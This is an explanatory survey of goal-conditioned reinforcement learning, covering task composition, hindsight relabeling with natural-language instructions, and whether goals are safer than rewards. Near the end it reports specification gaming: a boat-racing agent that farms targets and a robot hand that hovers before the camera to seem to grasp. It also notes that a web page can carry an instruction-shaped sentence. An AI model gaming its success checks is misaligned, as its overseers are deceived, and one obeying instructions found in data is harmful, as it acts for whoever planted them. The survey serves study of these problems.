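LTL lets a user join two goals with "and", but an agent that can pursue each goal separately may not be able to pursue both. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat looking for cheese. In one situation, the rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, so its best path bends towards the blue cheese on the way to the big one. In the other, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, and its path bends the other way. The best path for the combined goal collects both small cheeses on the way to the big one, and is not a blend of the two original paths. Averaging those paths could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones.

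They analyse such cases using the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. A goal's syntax is how someone writes it and combines it with other goals, and its semantics is the ranking of policies it stands for. For example, □¬spill and ¬◇spill differ in syntax but mean the same thing. A language has a compositional semantics if the meaning of a complex expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the rules for combining them. The rat's best paths don't contain enough information for a compositional semantics, because each path shows what to do about one small cheese but not how to fit in the other.

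Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, identified a class of tasks where stored values do contain enough information. The tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and future rewards are not discounted. An attempt ends when the agent stops at one of a fixed set of goals. Tasks differ only in the reward for stopping, which is high at the goals a task accepts and low at the others.

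An ordinary value function is not enough even here, because it reflects only the accepted goal that is best to reach from the current state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore store a value for every goal, and impose a large penalty if the agent stops at a different one. Take a corridor where the agent can stop at cells 1, 3 or 5. Each move costs 0.1, stopping at an accepted goal earns 2, and stopping at any other goal costs 0.1. From cell 2, the best values are:

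| | Stop at 1 | Stop at 3 | Stop at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: cell 1 or 5 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Task B: cell 3 or 5 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| A and B: smaller value | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| A or B: larger value | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

For "A and B", the agent walks to cell 5, even though going left is best for A alone and stopping at cell 3 is best for B alone. The values for "not A" are the values for accepting every goal plus those for accepting none, minus the values for A. The agent can therefore solve any combination of learned tasks without further training, which adding ordinary goal values did not allow.

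*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that the method needs only two value functions, however many goals there are. The original method used six for 16 goals. Every column in the table contains only two different numbers, one for when the task accepts that goal and one for when it doesn't. The agent can therefore use unions, intersections and complements of sets to work out which goals the combined task accepts, then look up the right number for each.

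The algebra breaks down if actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a drinks machine has three buttons:

| | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of tea | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Chance of coffee | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Chance of either | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Button 1 is the best choice for the goal "tea or coffee", even though other buttons are better for tea alone and for coffee alone. An agent that scored each button by the larger of its tea and coffee values would therefore not choose Button 1. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every non-empty set of goals has a different best action, so 16 goals can have 65,535 different best actions, one for each set.

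In practice, the loss in performance depends on how random the outcomes are. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their combined policies remained optimal or very close to it when they relaxed the assumptions, including the one that each action has a certain outcome. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof varied the chance that a move in a grid of rooms would go in the wrong direction, from 0 to 50%. Both versions of the method stayed close to the best possible return when wrong moves were rare and fell below it as these became more common, but the version with two value functions lost less.

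The algebra can also express less than LTL. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the algebra is designed for shortest-path problems. "Not cell 3" means that the agent must not stop in cell 3, but it may pass through. "A and B" means stopping in a state that satisfies both, which differs from the rat's task of visiting several places in turn.

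In 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues combined the algebra with reward machines in a method called Skill Machines, which can follow LTL instructions without further training. A machine tracks progress through the formula, and each of its states selects a Boolean combination of learned skills. The method also adds to the environment's state a record of which constraints the agent has broken. In a simulated office, one such task is to deliver coffee before picking up the mail.

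### Reaching one goal without ruining the next

Chaining skills or goals raises a problem when the goals don't specify the whole state. Suppose a wheeled robot has to pass through a doorway and then reach a desk round the corner. At full speed it reaches the doorway in 10 steps, but then it crashes into the opposite wall and can't continue. If it slows down, it reaches the doorway in 14 steps and the desk in 24. A policy trained only to reach the doorway goes at full speed, because with a discount factor of 0.99, arriving in 10 steps has a value of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, while arriving in 14 has a value of 0.99¹⁴ = 0.87.

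Serris and colleagues give the policy two goals at once. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the first goal, then continues the attempt and earns another 1 for reaching the second. In the example, full speed is still worth 0.90, but slowing down is now worth 0.87 + 0.79 = 1.65. Relabeling replaces both goals with states that the agent reached later in the same attempt, in the order it reached them.

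They tried two versions, in which the second goal was either the next one in the sequence or the final one. The version with the final goal has to query the planner every time it relabels a step, to find what the next goal would have been. On navigation and pole-balancing tasks, where an expert-designed planner supplied the sequences, the version with the next two goals was usually more stable and needed less experience. They attribute this to the shorter distance over which value estimates have to propagate. Looking two goals ahead can still be insufficient if an early choice blocks the third goal.

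### Goals as programs

People's own goals are often harder to classify than these. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked participants to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, and collected 98 games. They translated each description by hand into a small programming language based on one that planning researchers use. Every program has a part that describes how to play and a part that computes the score, and some also have instructions for setting up the room or a condition for ending the game. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone's play to compute the score.

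Unlike a single LTL formula, a program of this kind can, for example, count successful throws or give more points for harder ones. Like a reward function, it assigns numerical values, but the player chooses them as part of the game.

The games shared many parts. Ignoring which objects were involved, Davidson and colleagues found 126 distinct structures in the programs. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 appeared only once. Participants also took physics into account without being told to, proposing games that involved throwing balls or stacking blocks but never stacking balls.

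The researchers then built a model to generate new games. It scores each program on 89 features, using weights learned by comparing the real games with randomly damaged versions. An evolutionary search changes and recombines programs, keeping the best of each type. Half of the 2,000 programs it produced scored higher than the median human game. This shows that the search works, but the model assigned the scores itself, so people's opinions of the games are a better test.

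A hundred new participants rated games on seven qualities, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. When a generated game was of the same type as some human game, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of human games on any of the seven. When it was of a type that no earlier participant had invented, raters found it harder to understand and less fun to play than the human games, and less human-like than both the human games and the other generated games. The individual parts of these games often made sense but didn't fit together, as in a game that combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks.

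### What an agent must know to reach such goals

An agent that can pursue many sequences of goals has to deal with many situations, which suggests that it must have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. Their method uses a policy and its goals to find a model of the environment, whereas planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find the goal.

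A world model here is an estimate of the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Its goals are LTL formulas built from conditions that must hold now, next or eventually. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals it lists in sequence. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

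The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. This is the regret bound, and δ is the failure rate relative to an ideal agent. The theorem then says that the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a worn button starts a machine with probability 0.7, and we want to recover this number from the policy. The goal gives the agent two options:

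1. Take action a first, then press the button ten times, with the machine starting at most k times.
2. Take action b first, then press the button ten times, with the machine starting more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which option it has chosen. With k = 6, the chance of at most six starts is 35%, so an ideal agent takes action b. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it takes action a. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. This method needs only the policy's first action under each goal, so nobody has to press the button.

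If the goal only required the right results to occur eventually, the agent could achieve it by pressing as many times as necessary. Richens and colleagues word the goal with "until" so that every press counts.

Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because each press takes two subgoals and the first action takes one. For a true probability of 0.7, the theorem guarantees these maximum errors:

| Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
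|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. For example, an agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect agent at depth 2,001 reveals as much as a perfect agent does at depth 201.

The guarantee does not hold at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that the policy of an agent that optimizes only for the next step puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. If one button works more often than another, such an agent only has to identify the better button, not whether that button works 70% or 90% of the time.

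The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer recordings of random behaviour could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Good average performance was enough in this small environment, but there is no proof that it is enough in general.

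Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, meaning that any general agent must learn a model in training. The theorem supports this only in a limited sense. It shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with a model or stores one in a recognisable form. A lookup table with the right first action for each of these bets would also pass the test. Developers can still train agents without building an explicit model, as long as the agents learn the information during training.

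The competence assumption is also demanding. The proof needs only a small family of goals, but these goals involve counting outcomes, and a robot that is good at housework may be bad at making the machine start at most seven times in ten. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, but leave finding them to future work. The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, such as most robots with cameras.

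Even a perfect agent's policy can fail to reflect rare events. If the arm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of knocking the cup off the shelf, the theorem's error bound at depth 201 is about 0.001, ten times that probability. An agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem at that depth even if its policy implied that the cup never falls.

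## Natural-language instructions as goals

A goal-conditioned policy can take as its goal a sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf," which is how most people would express what they want a robot arm to do. The sentence alone produces no reward, so training also requires a judge C(τ, ℓ), which returns 1 if the trajectory τ satisfies the sentence ℓ and 0 otherwise. A language goal therefore consists of both ℓ and C.

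Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, show how little of the formalism has to change. They take the usual step cost, remove the goal map and the distance, and let the judge decide:

r = 0 if C(s′, ℓ) is true, and r = −1 otherwise.

In one simulation, an arm faces two objects and receives an instruction such as "reach the green cube". A short program checks only the latest state and counts the attempt as a success if the arm touches the correct object without pushing either object far. The Bellman update is unchanged because the instruction is just another input.

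### How sentences differ from target states

Many states satisfy the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", since any spot on the shelf will do. A single state can also satisfy several instructions. Depending on where the objects started, a cup on the shelf can satisfy "put something on the shelf", "clear the table" and "get the cup off the floor". Röder and colleagues therefore had to drop the goal map, which assigns each state exactly one goal.

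Sentences can also refer to more than the final state:

| Instruction | What the judge has to see |
|---|---|
| Put the cup on the shelf | The final state |
| Move the cup to the left | The first and final states |
| Put the cup on the shelf, then close the drawer | The order of the two events |
| Put the cup on the shelf without touching the plates | Every step |
| Put the cup on the shelf gently | The motion throughout |

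A designer could express the order and the prohibition in temporal logic. But unlike a sentence, a formula provides an exact test of success. The word "gently" doesn't specify a maximum force, so two people can watch the same attempt and disagree about whether it succeeded.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

A person can judge whether an agent followed almost any instruction, but has to watch every attempt. A program is fast and consistent, but somebody has to write a test for each kind of instruction. Many recent systems use a trained model instead. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can answer questions about a video of the attempt, and a language model can do the same with a written record. These models can handle new instructions without new code, but they make mistakes.

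Even a judge with a low error rate can reward mostly failures early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts on average 9.5 of the 10 successes and 49.5 of the 990 failures, so only about 16% of the rewarded attempts are successes. Once the agent succeeds half the time, 95% of the attempts the same judge rewards are successes.

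### Three ways to give an agent a sentence

In the simplest design, a text encoder turns the instruction ℓ into a list of numbers f(ℓ), which the policy π(a | s, f(ℓ)) takes as its goal. Vision-language-action models such as π₀.₅ work this way, with one large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, use the design in Craftax-Classic, a version of the game that Matthews and colleagues used. A vision-language model takes the screen image and generates a short list of goals with priorities, and the policy receives these goals in encoded form along with the screen image. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the highest success rate on 15 of the game's 22 achievements and the second highest on the other seven.

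This design allows the policy to ignore the instruction. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with a real robot that had learned nine tasks from demonstrations. When they gave it a new instruction, it often reached for the wrong object, for example grasping the tape whatever the instruction was.

Another design translates the sentence into a goal image and then tries to reach it. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, from 2020, did this with a simulated arm that pushed one or two pucks around a table. The arm first learned to reach arbitrary images without language. A second network then learned to take the current image and an instruction such as "move blue puck North" and produce an encoded goal image for the arm to reach. It kept producing goals until the arm completed the instruction or ran out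 of time. The system placed the pucks more accurately than two agents that turned instructions directly into movements, including one that was given the pucks' exact positions. However, the second network learned from a reward based on each puck's distance from its correct place, so somebody had to define that place for all 37 instructions.

Image generators have since made this design more practical. In 2023, Kevin Black and colleagues adapted an image-editing model to turn the current camera image and an instruction into an image of the scene a little later in the task. A goal-reaching policy then used that image as its goal. In 2025, Qingqing Zhao and colleagues combined the two steps in one network, which generates an image of the near future and then the movements. A user can inspect such an image before the robot moves. But the image has to show the cup at one spot, even though any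 spot on the shelf would satisfy the instruction, and a single image can't show "gently".

The third design maps instructions and images into a shared representation. In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023), one policy network takes a task code z from either of two encoders, one for instructions and one for pairs of start and goal images. Training brings the two codes together if the instruction and images belong to the same recording, and pushes them apart otherwise. The policy can then train on recordings without text, since any recording supplies its own start and end images, and only a smaller set needs written instructions.

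The image encoder needs the starting image because instructions often describe a change, such as moving a pan to the left, and the final image alone doesn't show where the pan came from. But the two images don't show what happened between them. If the arm moves gently in one recording and violently in another, and the first and last images are the same, the image encoder gives both recordings the same code. Training therefore moves the codes for "put the cup down" and "put the cup down gently" towards that same code, and the policy can fail to distinguish the two instructions. In 2025, Vivek Myers and colleagues extended the approach by also aligning the code of each state with the codes of later states in the same recording, which helped robots follow instructions with several steps.

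### Relabeling with sentences from a fixed list

With no goal map to supply the new goal, hindsight relabeling with sentences has an extra source of error:

1. The agent receives an instruction ℓ and acts, and the program records the trajectory τ.
2. A describer, which may be a program or a trained model, writes an instruction ℓ′ that τ seems to satisfy.
3. A judge checks whether τ really satisfies ℓ′.
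4. The program stores a copy of the attempt with ℓ′ in place of ℓ and the new reward.
5. The agent trains on the copy, and often on the original too.

Röder and colleagues first used a hand-written program to relabel attempts. If the arm is told to reach the green cube but touches the blue one, the program replaces the instruction with "reach the blue cube". If the arm touches nothing, the program keeps the original instruction, because no instruction in the task describes that outcome. They then replaced the program with a network that learns from the arm's successes to predict the instruction from the sequence of states. They report that the network's labels improved learning by a third.

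*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies relabeling to language models. The model receives a question with an instruction and samples an answer. A script compares this answer with the known one and rewrites the instruction to fit the result, so a wrong answer is paired with an instruction that it satisfies. The model then trains on the new pairs by supervised learning, which raises the probability of each answer given its new instruction. An additional loss term lowers the probability of the same answer under other instructions, since the model could otherwise learn to ignore the instruction.

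On 12 reasoning tasks, the method raised the average accuracy of FLAN-T5-large, a small model by today's standards, from 26.8% to 67.7%. Training only on the correct answers reached 56.2%, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 34.7%. About three-quarters of the method's lead over training on correct answers came from three tasks, two of which involved tracking shuffled objects. Each new label conveyed only whether the answer was right, so the model practised only two instructions, giving a right answer and giving a wrong one, and the second has no practical use.

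### Relabeling with sentences written by a language model

A language model can label an agent's behaviour with instructions that no designer listed in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, trained an agent in Craftax-Classic with all of the game's own rewards turned off. After each batch of play, a program turned every step into text, and a language model with 8 billion parameters suggested which instructions the agent might have been following. A much simpler check determined whether the agent had followed an instruction. It encoded the instruction and the description of each step as lists of numbers and counted the attempt as a success if their similarity passed a threshold. The agent drew its next instructions from a small store of new ones, with priority given to those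 it could complete only some of the time.

On the game's 22 official tasks, the agent had an average success rate of 33.1%. It completed about ten of them at least occasionally, while every other method completed fewer than four. It defeated a zombie in 88% of attempts and made a wooden pickaxe in 77%. The comparison included an agent trained on the game's true success signals. The researchers had expected it to mark an approximate upper limit, but true signals are of little use to an agent that hardly ever succeeds. The agent trained on true signals was still better at waking up after sleep. The researchers suggest that their own agent got worse at this because the store held only ten instructions, so rare ones dropped out.

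Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applied relabeling to language models that carry out tasks on websites. Suppose a user asks for a supplier below a certain price, and the agent compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the limit. It has failed at the request, but the record is a good example of comparing suppliers. The method has four stages:

1. A classifier sorts failures by type and discards runs with nothing to recover or with serious reasoning errors.
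2. An extractor lists what the agent actually found or did.
3. One language model writes a request that these results satisfy, and a second model from a different developer has to agree.
4. A program turns each accepted pair into training data.

For the main test, a weak agent produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Other language models then trained on these runs and attempted 200 different tasks. The results for a model with 7 billion parameters were:

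| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Random new requests for the failures | 20.4% |
| Relabeled failures without a confidence threshold | 22.3% |
| The full method | 26.5% |

The full method beat training on successes alone by 8.7 percentage points. Labeling runs with random requests gave 2.6 of these points, so part of the gain didn't depend on accurate labels. Relabeling all 3,000 runs cost less than $3. Relabeling helped less as the agent improved, because the remaining failures were harder to describe as successes. Two more rounds of collecting and relabeling runs raised the success rate only to 28.2%.

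In Ding's data, the agent was never trying to satisfy the new request. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) avoid this mismatch in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* by running the agent again. A language model rewrites the task so that the failed behaviour would have solved it, and the agent then attempts the new task from the start. About half of the failures became successes this way. The second run takes extra time, but it shows that the agent can complete the new task when it is trying to.

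### Training a robot on its relabeled failures

Xu and colleagues used relabeling to improve a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning. Their starting point was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same instruction and compares them. Each attempt gets an advantage

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

where R is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, every reward is 0, no attempt stands out, and the group teaches the robot nothing.

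Suppose two of the eight attempts put the tape in the bowl instead. The method picks one of the failed attempts at random and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model either reports that nothing meaningful happened or writes a new instruction, such as "put the tape in the bowl". In a second query, it scores all eight attempts on that instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. The two attempts that put the tape in the bowl now get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six get −0.58. All eight have to be scored on the same instruction because comparing scores for different tasks would mean little.

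The robot chose its actions for the old instruction, so the update has to correct for the change. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. On long attempts this product becomes useless. For example, a ratio of 0.94 at each of 400 steps multiplies to about 0.00000000002. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step. This introduces some bias but keeps learning stable, whereas the exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabeling.

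In a simulated kitchen, the untrained robot never closed the microwave, and GRPO alone stayed at 0% because it discarded almost every group. With relabeling, the robot learned from attempts with labels such as "pull the microwave door open" and closed the microwave in 60% of attempts after 60 training steps. On a larger set of simulated tasks with familiar scenes but new instructions, relabeling took 6 training steps to reach the level GRPO reached after about 30. With relabeling, the real robot's success rate on the green container rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO.

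Several control experiments suggest that the gains came from matching sentences to behaviour. Rewording the original instruction, rescoring the attempts on the original instruction and assigning random rewards each helped only slightly. The researchers also adapted the 2023 method for language models, which imitates relabeled attempts, to one set of tasks. After 20 training steps, it succeeded in 1.5% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

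### Wrong labels and incomplete labels

When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the groups and left everything else unchanged, success on the microwave task fell from 94% to 0%. In Ding's experiment, by contrast, random requests still did better than successes alone, possibly because Ding also had 500 real successes to learn from, while the microwave robot had none at the start.

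Errors seem easiest to prevent when the describer and the judge are allowed to decline to answer. Xu and colleagues found that their method learned more slowly without the option to say that nothing happened, because the model then invented instructions for idle attempts. Removing the "unsure" score or the list of objects also slowed learning. A much smaller vision-language model kept most of the benefit. In Ding's study, human raters found 5.9% of the accepted labels invalid with one model as judge and 2.9% with two different models. Without a confidence threshold, the share rose to 15%. However, raters considered more than a third of the labels rejected by the threshold to be valid.

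A low similarity threshold can also reward unfinished tasks. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues lowered theirs, the agent received rewards more often and learned faster at first. It later fell behind, apparently because some of those rewards were for partly completed tasks.

Relabeling an attempt with an accurate description can still train the agent to behave in ways people don't want. Suppose the arm puts the cup on the shelf and breaks a plate on the way. "Put the cup on the shelf" correctly describes part of what happened, and a judge that checks only the cup will accept it, so the attempt becomes an example of how to follow that instruction. Target positions have the same problem, since they leave out the plate too. But people who give an instruction in words usually expect the listener to infer unstated conditions, such as not breaking anything, and relabeling with a short caption trains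 the agent without them.

Useless moves cause a similar problem. In the four-bit puzzle, the relabeled attempt contained two useless flips. An agent can still find the shorter solution by learning a value function, but methods that imitate relabeled attempts copy the useless moves too. One response is to write an instruction that describes the whole path. In Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, an agent follows directions through realistic simulated buildings, and a vision-language model writes new directions for the route the agent took. If the agent made a detour, the new directions include it, so imitating the route is the correct way to follow them. The model is given one human-written example to keep its style close to that of the real instructions.

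Long descriptions are more likely to mention something that wasn't there, so Kim and colleagues weight each example by how well the text matches the images. Half the weight comes from comparing the whole text with the whole route. The other half depends on whether each landmark in the text appears in some image and whether each image matches some landmark. They report competitive results with a fraction of the human demonstrations that other methods use.

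Labels can also be too vague. Every attempt satisfies "move the arm", so in GRPO all eight attempts would get the same reward and the label would have no effect. A method that imitates relabeled attempts would learn that anything is a good response to a vague instruction. Choosing the label after seeing the outcome also favours lucky attempts, as it does with target states.

### Prompts as goals

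Zhang, Liu and colleagues based their method on a close correspondence between language models and goal-conditioned agents:

| Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Goal g | The instruction in the prompt |
| State s | The question and the text so far |
| Action a | The next token, which is a word or part of one |
| Policy π(a \| s, g) | The language model |
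| Reward R(τ, g) | The score from a checker or reward model |

For an agent that uses tools, the state also includes what the tools return. A checker might run tests on a program or compare a numerical answer with the known one. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response to a prompt. Both take the prompt as an input, so one rule covers every prompt, just as one goal-reaching reward covers every position of the cup.

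Training a model to follow instructions resembles goal-conditioned training with an open-ended goal space. Users will write prompts that never appeared in training, and the model has to generalise to them. Schaul and colleagues' network generalised to new goals that lay among its training goals on a grid. When goals are sentences, information about which ones are similar comes from the text encoder or the language model's earlier training. For instance, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' agent could also follow rewordings of the official tasks, such as "pick up logs from the ground" for "collect wood".

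A checker that returns yes or no defines a set of acceptable responses, much as a success predicate does for target states. A reward model gives graded scores, so the prompt is a goal only in the wide sense. Given the prompt "write a poem about rain", a reward model can rank ten acceptable poems from best to worst, but the user specified very little of that ranking.

*Planning without Search* (2025) applies offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning to large language models. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate value function on recorded interactions. This function serves as Q(s, a, g), where each goal g is a sentence describing a possible outcome, good or bad. Before acting, the language model proposes a line of thought, the value function estimates how likely each outcome is to follow, and the language model uses these estimates to revise its plan.

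### Where the comparison with prompts breaks down

The table has no row for the goal map because language-model training has no equivalent. A response that explains photosynthesis in 200 words satisfies "explain photosynthesis", "write 200 words about plants" and many other prompts. Relabeling requires choosing one of them, and the choice affects what the model learns.

Success is also less definite for an instruction than for a target state, such as a cup being within two centimetres of a given position. Ding's three human raters all had PhD-level training in language processing and a written record of each run, but they didn't always agree on whether the run satisfied the request. Their agreement score was 0.82 on WebArena and 0.79 on a second benchmark, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. People would probably agree less about a prompt such as "make this email friendlier".

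In the standard model, the goal g stays constant throughout an attempt and means the same thing in every state. In a conversation, the user may change the request halfway through, and an instruction such as "now do the same for the other file" can't be understood without the earlier messages. The program therefore can't relabel one message on its own, because later messages refer back to it.

Conversations also violate the assumption that the goal doesn't affect the dynamics, because the user knows what they asked for and reacts to whether they got it. If the user asks for a summary and the model writes a poem, the user will probably complain. Relabeling the conversation with the instruction "write a poem" would then produce an example in which the user asks for a poem, gets one and complains about it. This problem doesn't arise for a single answer, and it is small for websites that respond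 to clicks in the same way whatever the agent is trying to do.

A prompt also tends to contain more than one goal. Many products give the model standing instructions from a developer, such as "never delete files", and then add the user's task. The task ends when the model completes it, while the prohibition applies at every step of every task. Relabeling can replace the task, but it should keep the standing instructions. If the model deleted a folder and the new label is "free up disk space", the run completes the new task but still breaks the rule, so the judge has to check both.

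A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal and the state as separate inputs, and the training program decides what goes into each. A language model receives both as text in one sequence. If an agent looking for a supplier reads a web page that contains the sentence "order ten units now", that sentence is part of the state, but it has the same form as a goal. The model has to learn which sentences to follow as instructions and which to treat only as information about the world.

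## Whether goals are a safer specification than rewards

A user can change a prompt or a target position without retraining the agent. This is one reason to think that goals are a safer way to specify an objective than reward functions. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can name or show an outcome more reliably than they can put a price on every side effect.
2. A goal offers no intermediate points for an agent to farm.
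3. A user can change a goal at run time, whereas a reward function has its effect during training.
4. Goal-conditioned agents are therefore easier to direct.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the agent pursues the goal it receives. All three stated premises could be true of an agent that ignores its goal input.

### Side effects and the path to the goal

The first premise is plausible, since anyone can photograph a cup on a shelf, while even a reward for stacking two bricks took five carefully weighted terms. But naming an outcome doesn't specify what may happen on the way. Suppose the arm can get the cup to the shelf in 10 steps if it knocks a plate off the table, or in 14 steps if it goes around the plate. At γ = 0.99, the discounted arrival reward is 0.904 for the short route and 0.869 for the long one, so the best policy breaks the plate. This happens because the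 goal gives the plate no value, not because the user decided it was worth less than four steps.

A reward function has the same gap unless its designer thinks of the plate, but the gap is easier to repair in a reward function than in a goal. Once the designer has seen a broken plate, they only need to add a penalty for breaking it. A target position for the cup can't include a penalty, so the designer has to change the kind of goal, for example to "cup on the shelf and plate intact".

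A full-state goal would protect the plate even if no one had thought about it. But if a colleague takes the plate to eat from, the arm has to take it back to match the target state.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want another task done in the same place later. A broken plate rules out every later task that needs a whole one. Their method adds an auxiliary reward for keeping such tasks possible. If the agent finishes in state s, it receives

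β Σ F(g) V(s, g),

where V(s, g) is the best achievable value for goal g under the arrival reward, F(g) is the chance that g comes next, and β sets how much the future counts. On earlier steps, the agent gets a fraction 1 − γ of this amount. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as equally likely to be the next goal. The sum needs a value for every goal, which a universal value function can supply, so goal-conditioned learning helps to repair one of its own weaknesses.

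In the plate example, suppose there are ten possible next goals, each 20 steps away, and four need the plate. Their average value is 0.82 with the plate intact and 0.49 with it broken. If only the auxiliary reward at the end is counted, going round the plate is the better policy when β is above about 0.13.

An earlier approach, the reversibility reward, is based on a single future goal, returning to the starting state. It fails when the task can't be undone. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette loses the whole reward with the first egg, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid other irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

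Rewarding future options creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In one of their grid environments, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Later tasks might involve the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent's state with the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have reached by then. If each action has only one possible outcome, the agent's credit for each future goal is the smaller of that goal's values from the two states. The person would have eaten the sushi under the default policy, so the agent gets no credit for saving it.

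The researchers counted unwanted effects per attempt in five environments. In the last two, the agent collects coins among boxes that it can push into places where it can't get them back.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
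| Future tasks with a default, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with a default, learned values | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory in the environment with three boxes. The learned version, which uses a universal value function, can handle larger problems but still caused about one side effect per attempt in that environment.

The method also needs someone to supply the default policy, and it isn't obvious what "doing nothing" would mean for a car on a motorway. The proof that a default policy removes interference covers only deterministic environments. Harm lowers the auxiliary reward only if it makes some future goal harder to reach, so an agent would lose no reward for reading someone's private letters and putting them back.

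*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to a robot that receives one task after another. In one example, the robot had to move block A to a red region. A planner that considered only this task also put block F in the blue region. The next task required block B there, so the robot had to move F again. A planner that also estimated the effort of future tasks put F where it would not get in the way, although this made the first task take slightly more effort.

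### Passing the test without doing the task

The second premise addresses a real weakness of reward functions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known boat-racing agent that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. If its goal had been to finish the race, the targets would have had no value.

However, a goal puts all of the reward on the success test, and training favours whatever passes that test. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated agents with feedback from people who watched short video clips. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. The hand's reward came from human judgements, but a classifier that checks a camera image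 for success could make the same mistake.

Hovering has a greater advantage over grasping when the task is harder. Suppose hovering fools the camera 90% of the time. If a real grasp succeeds 95% of the time, the best policy is to grasp the object, but if the object is slippery and a real grasp succeeds only 60% of the time, it is to hover. If the object is glued to the table, hovering is the only way to score.

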